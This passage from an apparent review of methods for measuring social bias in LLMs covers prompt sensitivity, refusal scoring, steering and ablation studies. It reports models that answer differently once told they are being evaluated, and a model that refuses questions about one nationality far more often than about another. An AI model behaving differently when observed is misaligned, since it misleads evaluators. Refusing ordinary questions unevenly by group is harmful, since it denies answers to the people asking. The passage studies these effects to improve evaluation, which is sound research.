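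Cheng and colleagues first tried the method on a puzzle with no social content. They gave the models random strings of letters and asked how far each had been shifted along the alphabet. No answer was better than any other, yet each model gave some answers clearly more often than others. This shows that models can have stable preferences even when they have no basis for choosing, but it doesn't show where those preferences come from.

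The method needs log-probabilities for each answer option, so researchers can't use it on models like GPT-6 Astra. With only black-box access, they could get a rougher version of the same summary by sampling the model's answers repeatedly.

Of the three methods, this one comes with the most modest claim about what is inside the model. The prior describes how a model behaves "as if" it held certain beliefs. Cheng and colleagues state that the model does not store the prior as an object, and that they don't assume models reason in a Bayesian way. Their narrow error bars show that the average is precise, but can't show that anything in the hidden states corresponds to that average.

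### Comparing prompted associations with hidden states

Researchers can check directly whether an open-weight model's answers reveal how its hidden states are arranged. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) did this for eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and a version of Mistral 7B.

The researchers used 5,000 common nouns and two tasks. In the free-association task, a model gave five words in response to each noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times. In the forced-choice task, the model was given a noun and 16 others, and picked the two most closely related to the first. After 313 rounds, it had compared that noun with every other word on the list. Together, the tasks took more than 17.5 million trials.

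The researchers treated two nouns as similar in behaviour if they produced similar patterns of answers. They also measured the cosine between the nouns' hidden states at each layer, after subtracting the average vector to reduce anisotropy. They then correlated the two sets of similarities.

Forced choice matched the hidden states substantially better than free association. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the answers overlap. In forced choice, a model judges every noun against the same 4,999 others, whereas in free association it can give any response, so two related nouns may share few responses. This is a problem for Abramski and colleagues' networks, which depend on free associations, although spreading activation might recover some of the indirect links that a simple comparison of responses misses.

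The answers also helped predict similarities between the hidden states of held-out words, even after the researchers accounted for similarities in FastText, BERT and the other seven models. A model's answers therefore contain some information about its own hidden states beyond what nearly all models have in common.

This is the strongest support for the second half of premise 3, but it concerns the general layout of a vocabulary. Knowing that "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "algebra" would improve the correlation a great deal. Measuring bias depends on much smaller differences, such as whether "doctor" is slightly closer to "man" than to "woman", and a prompted test could miss those while getting the general layout right. Bai and colleagues' check on Llama 3 8B covered stereotypes, but it had only 133 usable responses. An experiment on stereotypes at the scale of Schiekiera and colleagues'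 would be a much better test.

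## How much prompted scores depend on the test

Researchers who measure bias through prompts have to decide how to word the prompts, which answers to offer and how to score a refusal. If small changes in these decisions lead to very different scores, a score may reflect the test more than the model.

### Tests that disagree

In *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (2024), Zayed, Mordido and colleagues compared three metrics, BOLD, HolisticBias and HONEST, on ten models with up to 6 billion parameters, including GPT-2. Each metric prompts a model with the start of a text that mentions a social group and measures how hostile or hurtful the continuation is. If the metrics measured the same bias, they would rank the models similarly, but the correlation between them was only 0.3 for gender and 0.18 for religion.

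Zayed and colleagues give six reasons why prompted bias scores depend on the test. A model may respond differently if a prompt's grammar changes, if its wording changes, or if it comes from a kind of text that was common in the training data. The metrics also measure different things. One measures toxicity, and another measures the use of words on a list of insults. Some prompts are more likely than others to lead to hurtful answers. The metrics also cover different groups. BOLD's gender prompts are about American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias also covers transgender and non-binary people.

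In their remedy, CAIRO, three language models each wrote five paraphrases of the original prompts. The method then tried different combinations of the 15 paraphrases and kept the combinations that made the metrics agree best. This raised the correlations to 0.90 for gender and 0.98 for religion.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because CAIRO selects the prompts that make the metrics agree. There are 3,003 ways to choose five paraphrases out of 15 for each metric, so there are about nine million possible pairs of choices for two metrics. With only ten models, some of those pairs could produce close agreement by chance. A fairer test would choose the prompts using some of the models and then check the correlation on the rest. Averaging over all the combinations, which avoids this selection, did not improve agreement. Zayed and colleagues also acknowledge that metrics can agree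 and still measure the wrong thing.

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, found similar disagreement among methods that differ more from one another. They ranked five models for nationality bias using the BBQ question set, ratings from another language model (an LLM judge), and a comparison of the sentiment in answers about different nationalities. They used the same list of nationalities for all three rankings. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second according to the judge and third on sentiment.

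Llama may have done badly on BBQ because its answers were cautious. In one question, someone brings a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event and complains that "the other one", meaning the British friend, was rude. Asked who is a rude guest, Llama answered "Not answerable", which BBQ marks as wrong. Berrayana and colleagues think the answer is defensible, since being rude once doesn't make someone a rude person. Either way, the answer isn't evidence of prejudice.

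The judge also scored some answers oddly. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, one model answered "They are competitive" and got 7 out of 10, which counted as unbiased. Llama's longer answer about historical, social and psychological factors got 5, which counted as biased.

Bias tests can disagree without any of them being faulty. *Dual-Metric Evaluation of Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which studied stereotypes in a Nepali context, found that a model's agreement with a stereotype poorly predicted whether it completed sentences in line with that stereotype. We would expect this if explicit and implicit bias are different things. Disagreement is a bigger problem when researchers combine such results into one number and call it the model's bias.

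### How many wordings to try

The standard reply to objections about wording is to use many templates. It is a good reply, but only if researchers count templates rather than answers. Suppose a test has T templates and the researcher runs each one R times. The standard error of the average score is

√(σ_T² / T + σ_R² / (T × R)),

where σ_T is the standard deviation between templates and σ_R is the standard deviation between runs of the same template. Suppose σ_T is 0.20 and σ_R is 0.27. With four templates and 50 runs of each, the standard error is 0.10. With 50 templates and four runs of each, it is 0.03, although both designs use 200 prompts. Running the same four templates thousands of times would barely help, because the first term would stay the same.

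More templates can't make two metrics agree if they measure different things, which may be why averaging didn't help Zayed and colleagues.

### Prompts that look like tests

Changing a prompt can also make it look more like a bias test. Gao and Kreiss (2025) studied this in six open-weight models in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*. They gave the models a physical attribute, such as long hair or a moustache, and measured the probability of "he", "she" and "they" as responses.

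Gao and Kreiss varied whether the prompts mentioned gender and whether they asked a question, as a typical test would. In the plainest version of one task, the model continued a sentence about the word that comes to mind on hearing a given attribute. A second version replaced "word" with "gendered pronoun". The other two versions turned these into questions. Gao and Kreiss used four types of task, though not every task allowed all four versions.

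They measured how far a change shifted the three pronouns' probabilities by adding up the absolute differences and halving the total. For example, if "he" fell from 0.7 to 0.3, "they" rose from 0.1 to 0.5 and "she" stayed at 0.2, the shift would be (0.4 + 0.4 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. A shift of 0 means the probabilities stayed the same, and 1 is the maximum.

The average shift was about 0.5 for most models. Gao and Kreiss take this to mean that the pronoun changed in roughly half of cases, but it could also mean that half the probability moved in every case. Mentioning gender usually had more effect than asking a question, although it barely affected Llama 3.1 8B. Across the models, the test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When the researchers made gender more prominent in two published bias tests, the scores shifted and sometimes reversed.

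Some shift is expected when a prompt asks for a pronoun instead of a word. But asking for a *gendered* pronoun should, if anything, make "they" less likely, because "they" is neutral. The increase in "they" suggests that the models had learned to prefer neutral language when gender is the topic.

Alignment training could easily produce this effect. If developers reward neutral answers to questions about gender and race, a model will learn to give neutral answers when a prompt resembles those questions. Published bias tests resemble them closely, but a request to rank ten CVs may not. A model can learn this without any concept of being tested, and Gao and Kreiss explicitly decline to claim that their models had one.

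*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models often recognize tests. Measurements of this ability also depend on the prompt, since a prompt that brings it out well in one model can do little better than chance in another.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether telling a model it is being tested changes its answers. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models' estimates leaned toward the good cause. The researchers then added a sentence at the start saying the prompt was part of a model evaluation. The bias shrank in almost every model they tried this on. It nearly disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed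 in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

This bias came from the models' preference for good causes, not from social stereotypes, and the added sentence may have worked partly as a warning to be careful. Still, if recognition has a similar effect in tests of social bias, it makes models look fairer than they are. A low score on an obvious test would then be only weak evidence that a model is fair, though a high score would still suggest bias.

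Gao and Kreiss recommend varying the prompts, reporting the range of scores and mixing in filler questions unrelated to bias, as psychologists do. Researchers could also run a test with and without Betley and colleagues' sentence telling the model about the evaluation. If the score dropped sharply when the sentence was added, the model probably wasn't behaving as carefully as it could under the original prompts.

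### When the model has to choose

In Bai and colleagues' association test, a model must write one of two names beside every word, so even a model with no stereotypes will produce some pattern. If a model chose between the names at random, with equal odds, for each of 14 words, seven about weddings and seven about offices, the score for a single answer would have a standard deviation of 0.27. But these random scores would be positive as often as negative, and the average over 50 answers would usually be within 0.08 of zero. Chance therefore can't explain Bai and colleagues' averages of 0.24 to 0.31.

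A general preference for one name can't explain them either. Models do have such preferences, and *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examines some among names and numbers that depend on the prompt. But if a model wrote "Ben" beside six of the seven office words and six of the seven wedding words, it would match six office words and one wedding word to the stereotyped name, for a score of 6/7 + 1/7 − 1 = 0. The average can differ from zero only if the model assigns the names differently to the two sets of words.

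A forced choice hides how weak a preference is, since slight preferences that all point the same way can produce a high score. *Name-Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which also makes models choose between two options, calls its method "intentionally contrived" and describes it as a test of associations more than of harm. Researchers could offer "either" as a third answer and report how often the model picks it.

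Forced choices also make some comparisons misleading. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) found strong implicit stereotypes but only mild explicit ones in six models. In the implicit test, a model saw ten names, five from each of two groups, and matched one to a word like "good" and another to a word like "bad". An answer counted as stereotyped if both names fit the stereotype. A model that picked two different names at random would give a stereotyped answer 28 percent of the time (5/10 × 5/9), and one that always picked a name from each group but matched them to the words at random would do so half the time.

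The explicit test asked how much the model agreed with a stereotyped statement, so a model could score zero by choosing "neutral". The implicit test had no neutral option, which may explain part of the gap between the two scores.

The computer scientist Jessica Hullman, in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), gave a broader reason not to be surprised by Bai and colleagues' results. Alignment training changes how a model responds to certain kinds of prompt but doesn't guarantee how it will respond to others. There are so many possible prompts that researchers can always find some that reveal bias. The size of the effect depends on how they sample prompts, models and training runs, and there is no agreed way to do this.

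Hullman also points out that we want models to keep some associations between groups and activities, including historical facts about who worked outside the home. She welcomes the findings as a warning to anyone who thinks the models are harmless. But she would judge a test partly by how often people are likely to give a model that task, and would compare the results with those of alternatives, such as leaving the decision to a person.

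### What to do with refusals

A model can treat a group worse by refusing to answer questions about it. Suppose a researcher sends a model 100 prompts about each of two groups. The model refuses 20 prompts about group A and 60 about group B, and eight of the remaining answers about each group are biased against that group. The measured rate of bias depends on how the researcher treats the refusals. It is 8% for both groups if refusals count as unbiased, 10% for A and 20% for B if they are excluded, and 28% for A and 68% for B if they count as biased.

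| Treatment of refusals | Bad outcomes, group A | Bad outcomes, group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 8 of 80 (10%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 2.0 |
| Count them as unbiased answers | 8 of 100 (8%) | 8 of 100 (8%) | 1.0 |
| Count them as harmful | 28 of 100 (28%) | 68 of 100 (68%) | 2.4 |

Counting refusals as unbiased makes the model look perfectly even-handed, although people asking about group B get an answer half as often.

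In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real data. They asked three small open-weight models about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. In one set of prompts, they asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting a room to the person. In another, they asked what action to take, for example on housing assistance. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. In the first set, Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second set, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

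The researchers then scored the answers with seven common tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four LLM judges. None detected the difference in refusals. In the first set, for example, the Llama-based judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. When the researchers included the refusals, that ratio fell to 2.03, so North Koreans, the group with more refusals, looked less mistreated.

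One word list, HurtLex, seemed to pick up the difference only because the software split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is on the list. Removing that entry made the effect disappear.

A better judge wouldn't solve the problem, because each tool evaluates one response at a time. A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so the unfairness is visible only when someone compares refusal rates across groups. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the scores for the answers.

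Even counting refusals requires care. Kashif and colleagues' original filter looked for "can't" with a straight apostrophe, so it missed 20 of Llama's refusals about North Koreans that had a curly one. That mistake would have lowered the ratio of refusal rates in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

Only one model refused anything in this study, so it can't show how common the problem is. But *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) also found 706 prompts that models answered under some descriptions of the user's identity and refused under others. Because the request stayed the same, the topic alone can't explain those refusals.

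### Newer models and indirect cues

Most of the evidence for a large gap between explicit and implicit bias comes from models released in 2024 or earlier. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including several newer ones. They rewrote BBQ questions to suggest a group through cues instead of naming it. For example, "an old man" becomes "Person A", who has wrinkles. They asked 110 people what each of 140 cues suggested to them and kept the 60 on which people largely agreed.

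When the text contained enough information to answer the question, all 11 models did well, with bias scores between −0.09 and 0.06 whether the text named the group or only hinted at it. The differences appeared when the text didn't contain the answer and the model should have said "unknown". In the table, a bias score of 0 means a model's guesses didn't lean toward or away from stereotypes overall.

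| Model | "Unknown", group named | "Unknown", group hinted at | Bias, group named | Bias, group hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of eight open-weight models | 87% | 27% | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

When the group was only hinted at, the open-weight models guessed far more often, and their guesses leaned toward stereotypes. The closed models also guessed more often, but their guesses leaned much less that way. GPT-5-mini guessed in 58 percent of cases, and its score implies that about 58 percent of those guesses fit the stereotype. Llama 3.3 70B guessed in 79 percent of cases, and about 75 percent of those guesses fit the stereotype. GPT-5-mini still made many unsupported assumptions about people, but the guesses that fit the stereotype and those that went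 against it mostly cancelled out in its score.

Keeping weights private doesn't make a model fairer. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.33 with hints, so the difference probably comes from how developers trained these particular models. Vedula and colleagues also tested the closed models on only 600 questions.

The hints caused most of the guessing. When the researchers replaced them with irrelevant details, such as a blue pen, the open-weight models almost always answered correctly. However, the questions that name the group come from existing public benchmarks, while those with hints are new. The models may have learned to answer "unknown" to the public questions, which would widen the gap.

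Scores also varied widely by type of bias. The open-weight models averaged 0.60 for caste and 0.11 for religion, and scores were lowest for gender. The study has no results on race because none of the cues for race passed the check with human readers. Bai and colleagues found some of their strongest effects on race.

Zhao and colleagues reported, based on the Llama family, that implicit bias grows as models get larger. ImplicitBBQ gives mixed support for this. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher than Llama 3.1 8B (0.39 versus 0.31), but the two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, scored almost the same.

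### What reasoning changes

In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) repeated Bai and colleagues' association test with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes that had shown consistent bias in the original study and ran each test 50 times.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
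| GPT-4.1 (without) and o3 (with) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The clearest evidence comes from Claude, because Apsel and Jones could turn reasoning on and off in the same model. Its score fell by 69 percent with reasoning on. The drop from GPT-4.1 to o3 could partly reflect other differences between those two models. Llama had no reasoning setting, so they told it to think step by step, which made no difference.

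Taking all the models together, reasoning significantly changed the scores for ten of the 15 stereotypes. The biggest effect was on associations between race and guilt, followed by gender and careers. Reasoning had almost no effect on skin tone or weight. Apsel and Jones suggest this is because words like "dark" and "thin" have ordinary meanings unrelated to people, which fits the earlier doubts about the skin-tone test.

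They also tested words with no social content. People rate "restore" and "cause" as neutral, but "restore" tends to appear near pleasant words and "cause" near unpleasant ones. The models' answers reflected this pattern, and reasoning didn't significantly change that. So reasoning may let models apply the values they learned in alignment training, rather than simply stopping them from relying on associations.

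We can't tell from these scores whether reasoning reduces bias in general or only on this test. Apsel and Jones acknowledge that reasoning models may just give more acceptable answers while keeping biases that show up elsewhere. The effect also varies between tests. Step-by-step prompting did not change Llama 3.3 70B's score on the association test, but in Vedula and colleagues' study it cut the same model's bias from 0.39 to 0.18 with hints.

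Findings from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to products that use reasoning. The models Bai and colleagues tested had no built-in reasoning stage, and Claude's results show that reasoning can make a threefold difference. But the findings are still relevant, because all four of the newer models in the table showed substantial bias without reasoning, and two of them also did with it. Anyone who publishes a score should state whether reasoning was on.

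### Checking a published score

To check someone else's result, a researcher needs the same model. Companies update closed models, as OpenAI does with "chat-latest", and eventually retire them. If a later test gives a lower score, the company may have reduced the bias, or the original result may have been wrong. Once the old model is gone, nobody can rerun the test on it to find out which.

If researchers test a dated version of a model, others can repeat the test until the company retires that version. Publishing every prompt and response, as Betley and colleagues did with an online browser of their models' answers, helps for longer. Other researchers can then look for missed refusals or apply a different scoring rule without access to the model, although they can't try new prompts.

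Open-weight models avoid most of this problem because anyone can keep a copy and run the same test years later, which is partly why Gao and Kreiss chose them. Whoever reruns the test still needs to know the original settings, including any quantization. Kashif and colleagues, for example, used 4-bit versions.

### Tests taken from real use

The most direct way to find out how a model behaves on a particular task is to give it that task. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) investigated whether simpler tests could replace this approach. They gave seven models three standard tests of gender stereotypes about occupations, including one that measured the probability of male and female words after a phrase like "accountant is". They also had the models write bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and exercises for English learners, all about people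 in various occupations.

The model with the least bias on the standard tests was no more likely than a randomly chosen model to have the least bias in the writing tasks. But bias in the three writing tasks was also only weakly correlated. A model that wrote balanced bedtime stories didn't necessarily write balanced language exercises. The results of a realistic test therefore apply mainly to its own task, and a hospital could not have learned much from either kind of test about how a model would treat its patients.

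An employer could instead test its own hiring tool by scoring pairs of real CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 15 points from differences in CV quality and 3 points from repeated runs of the same CV. Comparing 100 women's CVs with 100 different men's would give the average gap a standard error of about 2.2 points. Scoring the same 100 CVs under both a man's and a woman's name would reduce it to about 0.4, so the employer could detect a bias of one point.

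## Bias inside a model that its outputs do not show

Suppose an employer runs the paired test on 100 CVs and finds no gap between men and women. By premise 4, the model has passed the test that matters, because it can harm applicants only through its output. The main objection is that this result covers only those CVs and instructions. The model may still distinguish men's names from women's internally, and that distinction may affect its decisions when the instructions or applicants change.

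To test the objection, researchers look for models that treat groups equally in their outputs, measure how the hidden states differ between groups, and check whether that difference can change a decision.

### Changing a hidden state to see what happens

A difference between hidden states isn't enough to show bias. A model must represent an applicant's name to write a letter to them, so two names will produce different hidden states even in a fair model. The model is biased only if its decision depends on that difference.

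Steering is a way to find out. The researcher first runs many pairs of prompts that are identical except that one has a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name. At a given layer, each pair produces two hidden states, h_B and h_W. The average difference between them is a vector:

μ = average of (h_B − h_W).

The researcher then runs the model on a single prompt and replaces its hidden state h at that layer with

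h̃ = h + d × α × μ.

Here d is +1 for a push toward the Black-associated names and −1 for a push toward the White-associated ones, and α sets the strength of the push. The remaining layers compute the answer from the altered vector. Changing the name in the text shifts the hidden state by μ on average, so a push with α = 1 is about as large as the shift from changing the name.

The effect of steering a model's hidden state depends on how the later layers use that state. A toy model might have a hidden state of two numbers, one for creditworthiness and one for race, with −1 for White-associated names and +1 for Black-associated ones. If the model's score is 2 × credit + 0 × race, the model represents race but doesn't use it, so steering the race number by any amount won't change the score.

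Now suppose the score is 2 × credit − 0.01 × race, and the model approves anyone who scores at least 5.5. An applicant with a credit value of 3 scores 6.01 with a White-associated name and 5.99 with a Black-associated one, and gets the loan either way. The race values for the two names differ by 2, so steering with α = 40 adds 80 to the race value. This lowers the White-associated application's score to 5.21, and the model rejects it. Strong steering can flip a decision even when the model depends on race so weakly that it affects almost no real applicants.

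### Equal approval rates for mortgage applicants

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, used steering to study mortgage decisions. They created 1,500 pairs of applications. Each application listed a name, credit score range, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and US county. The two applications in a pair had the same finances, but one had a Black-associated name and the other a White-associated name, drawn from lists of 15 each. Their main model was the chat version of Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google with 48 layers. They allowed it only two answers, "A" for approve and "B" for deny.

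Gemma approved 27.27 percent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 percent of those with Black-associated names. It made different decisions in only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, favouring the White-associated name in 12 and the Black-associated name in 10. With so few disagreements, a true gap of more than about three quarters of a percentage point is unlikely. The model's confidence, measured as the logit for "A" minus the logit for "B", didn't differ significantly between the groups either. It approved applicants with high credit scores more often, so its decisions did depend on the contents of the applications.

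The hidden states did differ. Tripathy and Buckmann measured the length of μ at the last token, just before the model answers. The length grew from near zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the next-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the final one. They conclude that the model amplifies information about race and then suppresses it before answering.

These lengths are easy to misread because the hidden states themselves can also get longer from layer to layer. The difference began to grow at layer 24 and peaked at layer 46, but it was about 1 percent of the hidden state's length at both layers, so it grew little in relative terms. The sudden drop may be partly an artefact, because the study's software library usually rescales the final hidden state before returning it.

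### What it took to flip the decisions

For the steering test, Tripathy and Buckmann drew 100 pairs at random. Gemma had approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names, and they pushed the hidden states for these applications toward the Black-associated names. This had little effect in early or late layers, but in layers 18 to 24, a push with α = 40 turned almost all of the approvals into denials.

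The late layers might have failed to respond because the differences there were just noise. To check, the researchers took μ from layers 40 to 46 and added it at layer 24. With the vector from layer 46, a strength (α) of 10 was enough to flip every approval, so the difference at that layer contains something that affects the decision. But that vector is much longer than the one from layer 24, so a lower α doesn't mean a smaller change to the activations.

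A placebo test repeated the experiment with pairs of names from the same racial group. These pairs produced much shorter vectors, which flipped far fewer decisions. This suggests that not just any change of name produces the effect. However, a shorter vector gives a weaker push at the same α, so the difference could be due to the vectors' length rather than their direction. A fairer placebo would scale the same-race vectors to the length of the original one.

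The effect was also mostly in one direction. Pushing applications with Black-associated names toward the White-associated ones changed few decisions, and no push reliably turned denials into approvals. Tripathy and Buckmann interpret this as a directional bias that output tests can't detect. The asymmetry is evidence against another explanation, that any large push garbles the information about an applicant's finances and the model then gives its usual answer, denial. In that case, a push toward the White-associated names should also have turned many approvals into denials.

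Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B also had equal approval rates and a difference that grew through the layers, but they responded differently to steering. In Qwen, steering worked best on applications with Black-associated names, the opposite of Gemma, and it worked in later layers. In Llama, steering didn't reliably flip decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the combined probability of "A" and "B" fell below 0.5, so more than half of the probability went to tokens that weren't answers. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect this has to do with Llama's smaller size and don't take it as evidence that Llama is robust.

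Tripathy and Buckmann also used sparse autoencoders to try to identify what the race-related difference, μ, consists of. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a hidden state into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these features correspond to a recognizable concept. They applied autoencoders to four of Gemma's layers and found no features related to race. They suggest that the information may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with 16,000 features are too small to isolate it. μ may also partly reflect other differences between the two lists of names, such as how common the names are.

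The experiment also cannot show that alignment training taught Gemma to suppress race. The natural comparison is the version without that training, but it approved every application regardless of credit risk.

The size of the push is the biggest reason for caution. If μ is about 1 percent of the hidden state's size, a push with α = 40 adds a vector about 40 percent as large as the hidden state. Changing an applicant's name gives a push with α of about 1. Tripathy and Buckmann had already tested pushes of that size in their 1,500 pairs and found no measurable difference in approval rates.

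### Steering within a realistic range

Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, tried to avoid extreme steering. They built a vector for race or gender from a collection of texts, giving more weight to those the model associated strongly with one group. They then used a separate set of texts to scale the vector so that steering strengths from −1 to 1 would cover the range the model normally represents.

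They also removed any direct mention of the group from the test prompts, and reset each hidden state to a neutral point before steering:

h′ = (h − ρ v̂) + λ v.

Here v̂ is v scaled to length 1, and ρ measures how far the hidden state already lies along that direction, compared with neutral texts. Subtracting ρ v̂ removes this signal, and adding λ v puts back a chosen amount. The researchers varied λ from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2 and fitted a straight line to the outputs, whose slope is the bias score. If the conviction rate rises by five points as λ goes from 0 to 1, the score is 5.

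The study compared steering with ordinary prompted tests on four tasks: deciding court cases, rating loan applicants, admitting students and answering medical exam questions. Most models showed little bias on admissions and medicine by either method, which is reassuring because a method that found bias everywhere could not distinguish biased models from unbiased ones.

In the court task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream white American English. Conviction rates for the two dialects differed by only about 2.5 points for Saul-7B, a model specialized in law, but steering gave a score of about 20.

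The researchers then tried a second version of each method. They stated the defendant's race in the prompted test, and for steering they built a new vector from texts that people had written as themselves and as someone of another race. A positive number in the table means more convictions for Black defendants.

| Model | Prompted, by dialect | Prompted, race stated | Steered, first vector | Steered, second vector |
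|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral 8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

Saul-7B's prompted score changed sign, from 2.91 to −14.70. Its steered score stayed positive but fell by more than three quarters. Cyberey and colleagues attribute that drop to the two vectors coming from different layers and having different scales. For the other three models, the two steered scores were close.

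They count this consistency in favour of steering, but two consistent measurements can both be wrong about how a model will behave. When the prompt stated that the defendant was Black, all four models convicted less often, which is the opposite of what the steered scores suggest. This may be because alignment training makes models careful when a prompt names a race, as it seems to in other bias tests. If so, steering may measure an association that this caution normally overrides. The prompted result would be a better guide to how the model would treat defendants whose race appears in the file.

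### Checking a steered result against real names

To test whether steering detects biases that real inputs can produce, Cyberey and colleagues returned to the loan task, in which models rated 1,000 real applicant profiles from Germany as good or bad credit risks. When the prompt stated the applicant's sex, Llama 3.1 8B rated women as bad risks slightly less often than men, by 0.69 points. Steering gave a score of 5.11, which suggested a much larger bias in the same direction.

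The researchers then left out the applicant's sex and added first names, using US birth records to grade names from entirely male to entirely female. With names from the two extremes, the gap rose to 4.26 points, close to the steered score. In a version of Llama specialized in finance, stating the sex suggested a bias against women, while steering and first names both suggested a bias against men.

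This is the paper's best evidence because the steered score is tested as a prediction about real inputs. Llama had a bias that the first prompted test mostly missed, and a first name could reveal it. But the gap fell to 1.26 points when slightly less one-sided names were included, so the close match depends on using the most one-sided names. In Qwen2.5 7B, steering revealed about as much bias as stating the applicant's sex.

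Steering might also have disturbed other information about the applicants. Cyberey and colleagues checked this by calculating how much of the variation in a model's ratings came from each of the other variables alone, such as credit history or savings. For the most important variables, steering changed these shares by at most 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. Disturbed information is therefore unlikely to explain the steered scores. The names may have changed more than the applicant's apparent gender, which makes the agreement between the name and steering results a little less convincing.

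### Removing the race signal instead of amplifying it

Amplifying a signal shows what it could do to a decision. Removing it is a better test of whether the model already uses it. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with models that screened CVs. They found a direction u for race and another for gender, and edited the hidden state v at every layer and token:

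v′ = v − (v·u − b) u.

The term v·u measures how far the hidden state lies along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If Black-associated names averaged 3 and White-associated names averaged 1, b would be 2. The edit would then set every applicant's value to 2, leaving no difference along that direction for the model to use.

The researchers first gave four open-weight models simple prompts that told them not to discriminate. The racial gaps in the share of candidates the models would interview were less than two percentage points. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The instructions against discrimination stayed the same, but all four models became biased. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11.

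The bias favoured Black over White candidates and women over men in every model and setting where it appeared. Three closed models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's description of its culture. Removing the phrases about diversity from that description made little difference.

Editing the hidden states of the open-weight models usually reduced the gaps to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. Although Karvonen and Marks found the directions using short synthetic prompts, the edit worked on real CVs, even when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. The edit also lowered scores on a general knowledge exam by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points.

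These results support the objection to premise 4 better than the mortgage study does. The models treated groups almost equally in a simple test and unequally in a more realistic one, and removing an internal signal of ordinary size mostly closed the gap. So the models were probably using that signal. But Karvonen and Marks found the bias by changing the prompts, which is also how they found it in the closed models. They needed white-box access only to explain and reduce it.

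Both studies used Gemma 3 12B. In the mortgage experiment, pushing its hidden states toward Black-associated names led to denials, whereas in the hiring experiment, the model favoured Black candidates. The tasks differ, but a prediction about job applicants based on the mortgage result would have got the direction of the bias wrong.

### When a model represents race too weakly

A language model can give more biased answers when its internal representation of race is weaker. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) showed this by comparing Llama 3 models before and after alignment training. Its tests build on the word associations in an earlier study by Bai and colleagues.

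In the explicit test, the models rated how far they agreed with statements linking "black" to words like "revolver" and "white" to words like "wallet". In the implicit test, they matched "black" and "white" with such words directly. Alignment training reduced explicit bias in Llama 3 70B from 49.6 percent of answers to 8.1 percent. But it raised implicit bias, for which random matching would score 50 percent, from 64.1 to 91.4 percent.

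To find out why, the researchers used the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the hidden states for "black" and "white" from the implicit test into a new prompt, which asked whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The copied states shifted the aligned model's answer toward "color" but produced no strong preference for either answer in the unaligned model. The aligned model could still represent race, since hidden states from prompts with names like DeShawn and Jake shifted its answer strongly toward "race".

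Sun and colleagues suggest that the model's learned caution about race takes effect only when it represents a word as racial. In an ambiguous prompt, it treats "black" as a colour and makes the association without that caution. To test this, they replaced the hidden states for "black" and "white" with ones from the text "Race: black and white". This reduced stereotyped answers from 97.3 to 71.2 percent and worked best in early layers. Training the model to read the words as racial reduced stereotyped answers to 42.4 percent and also reduced explicit bias.

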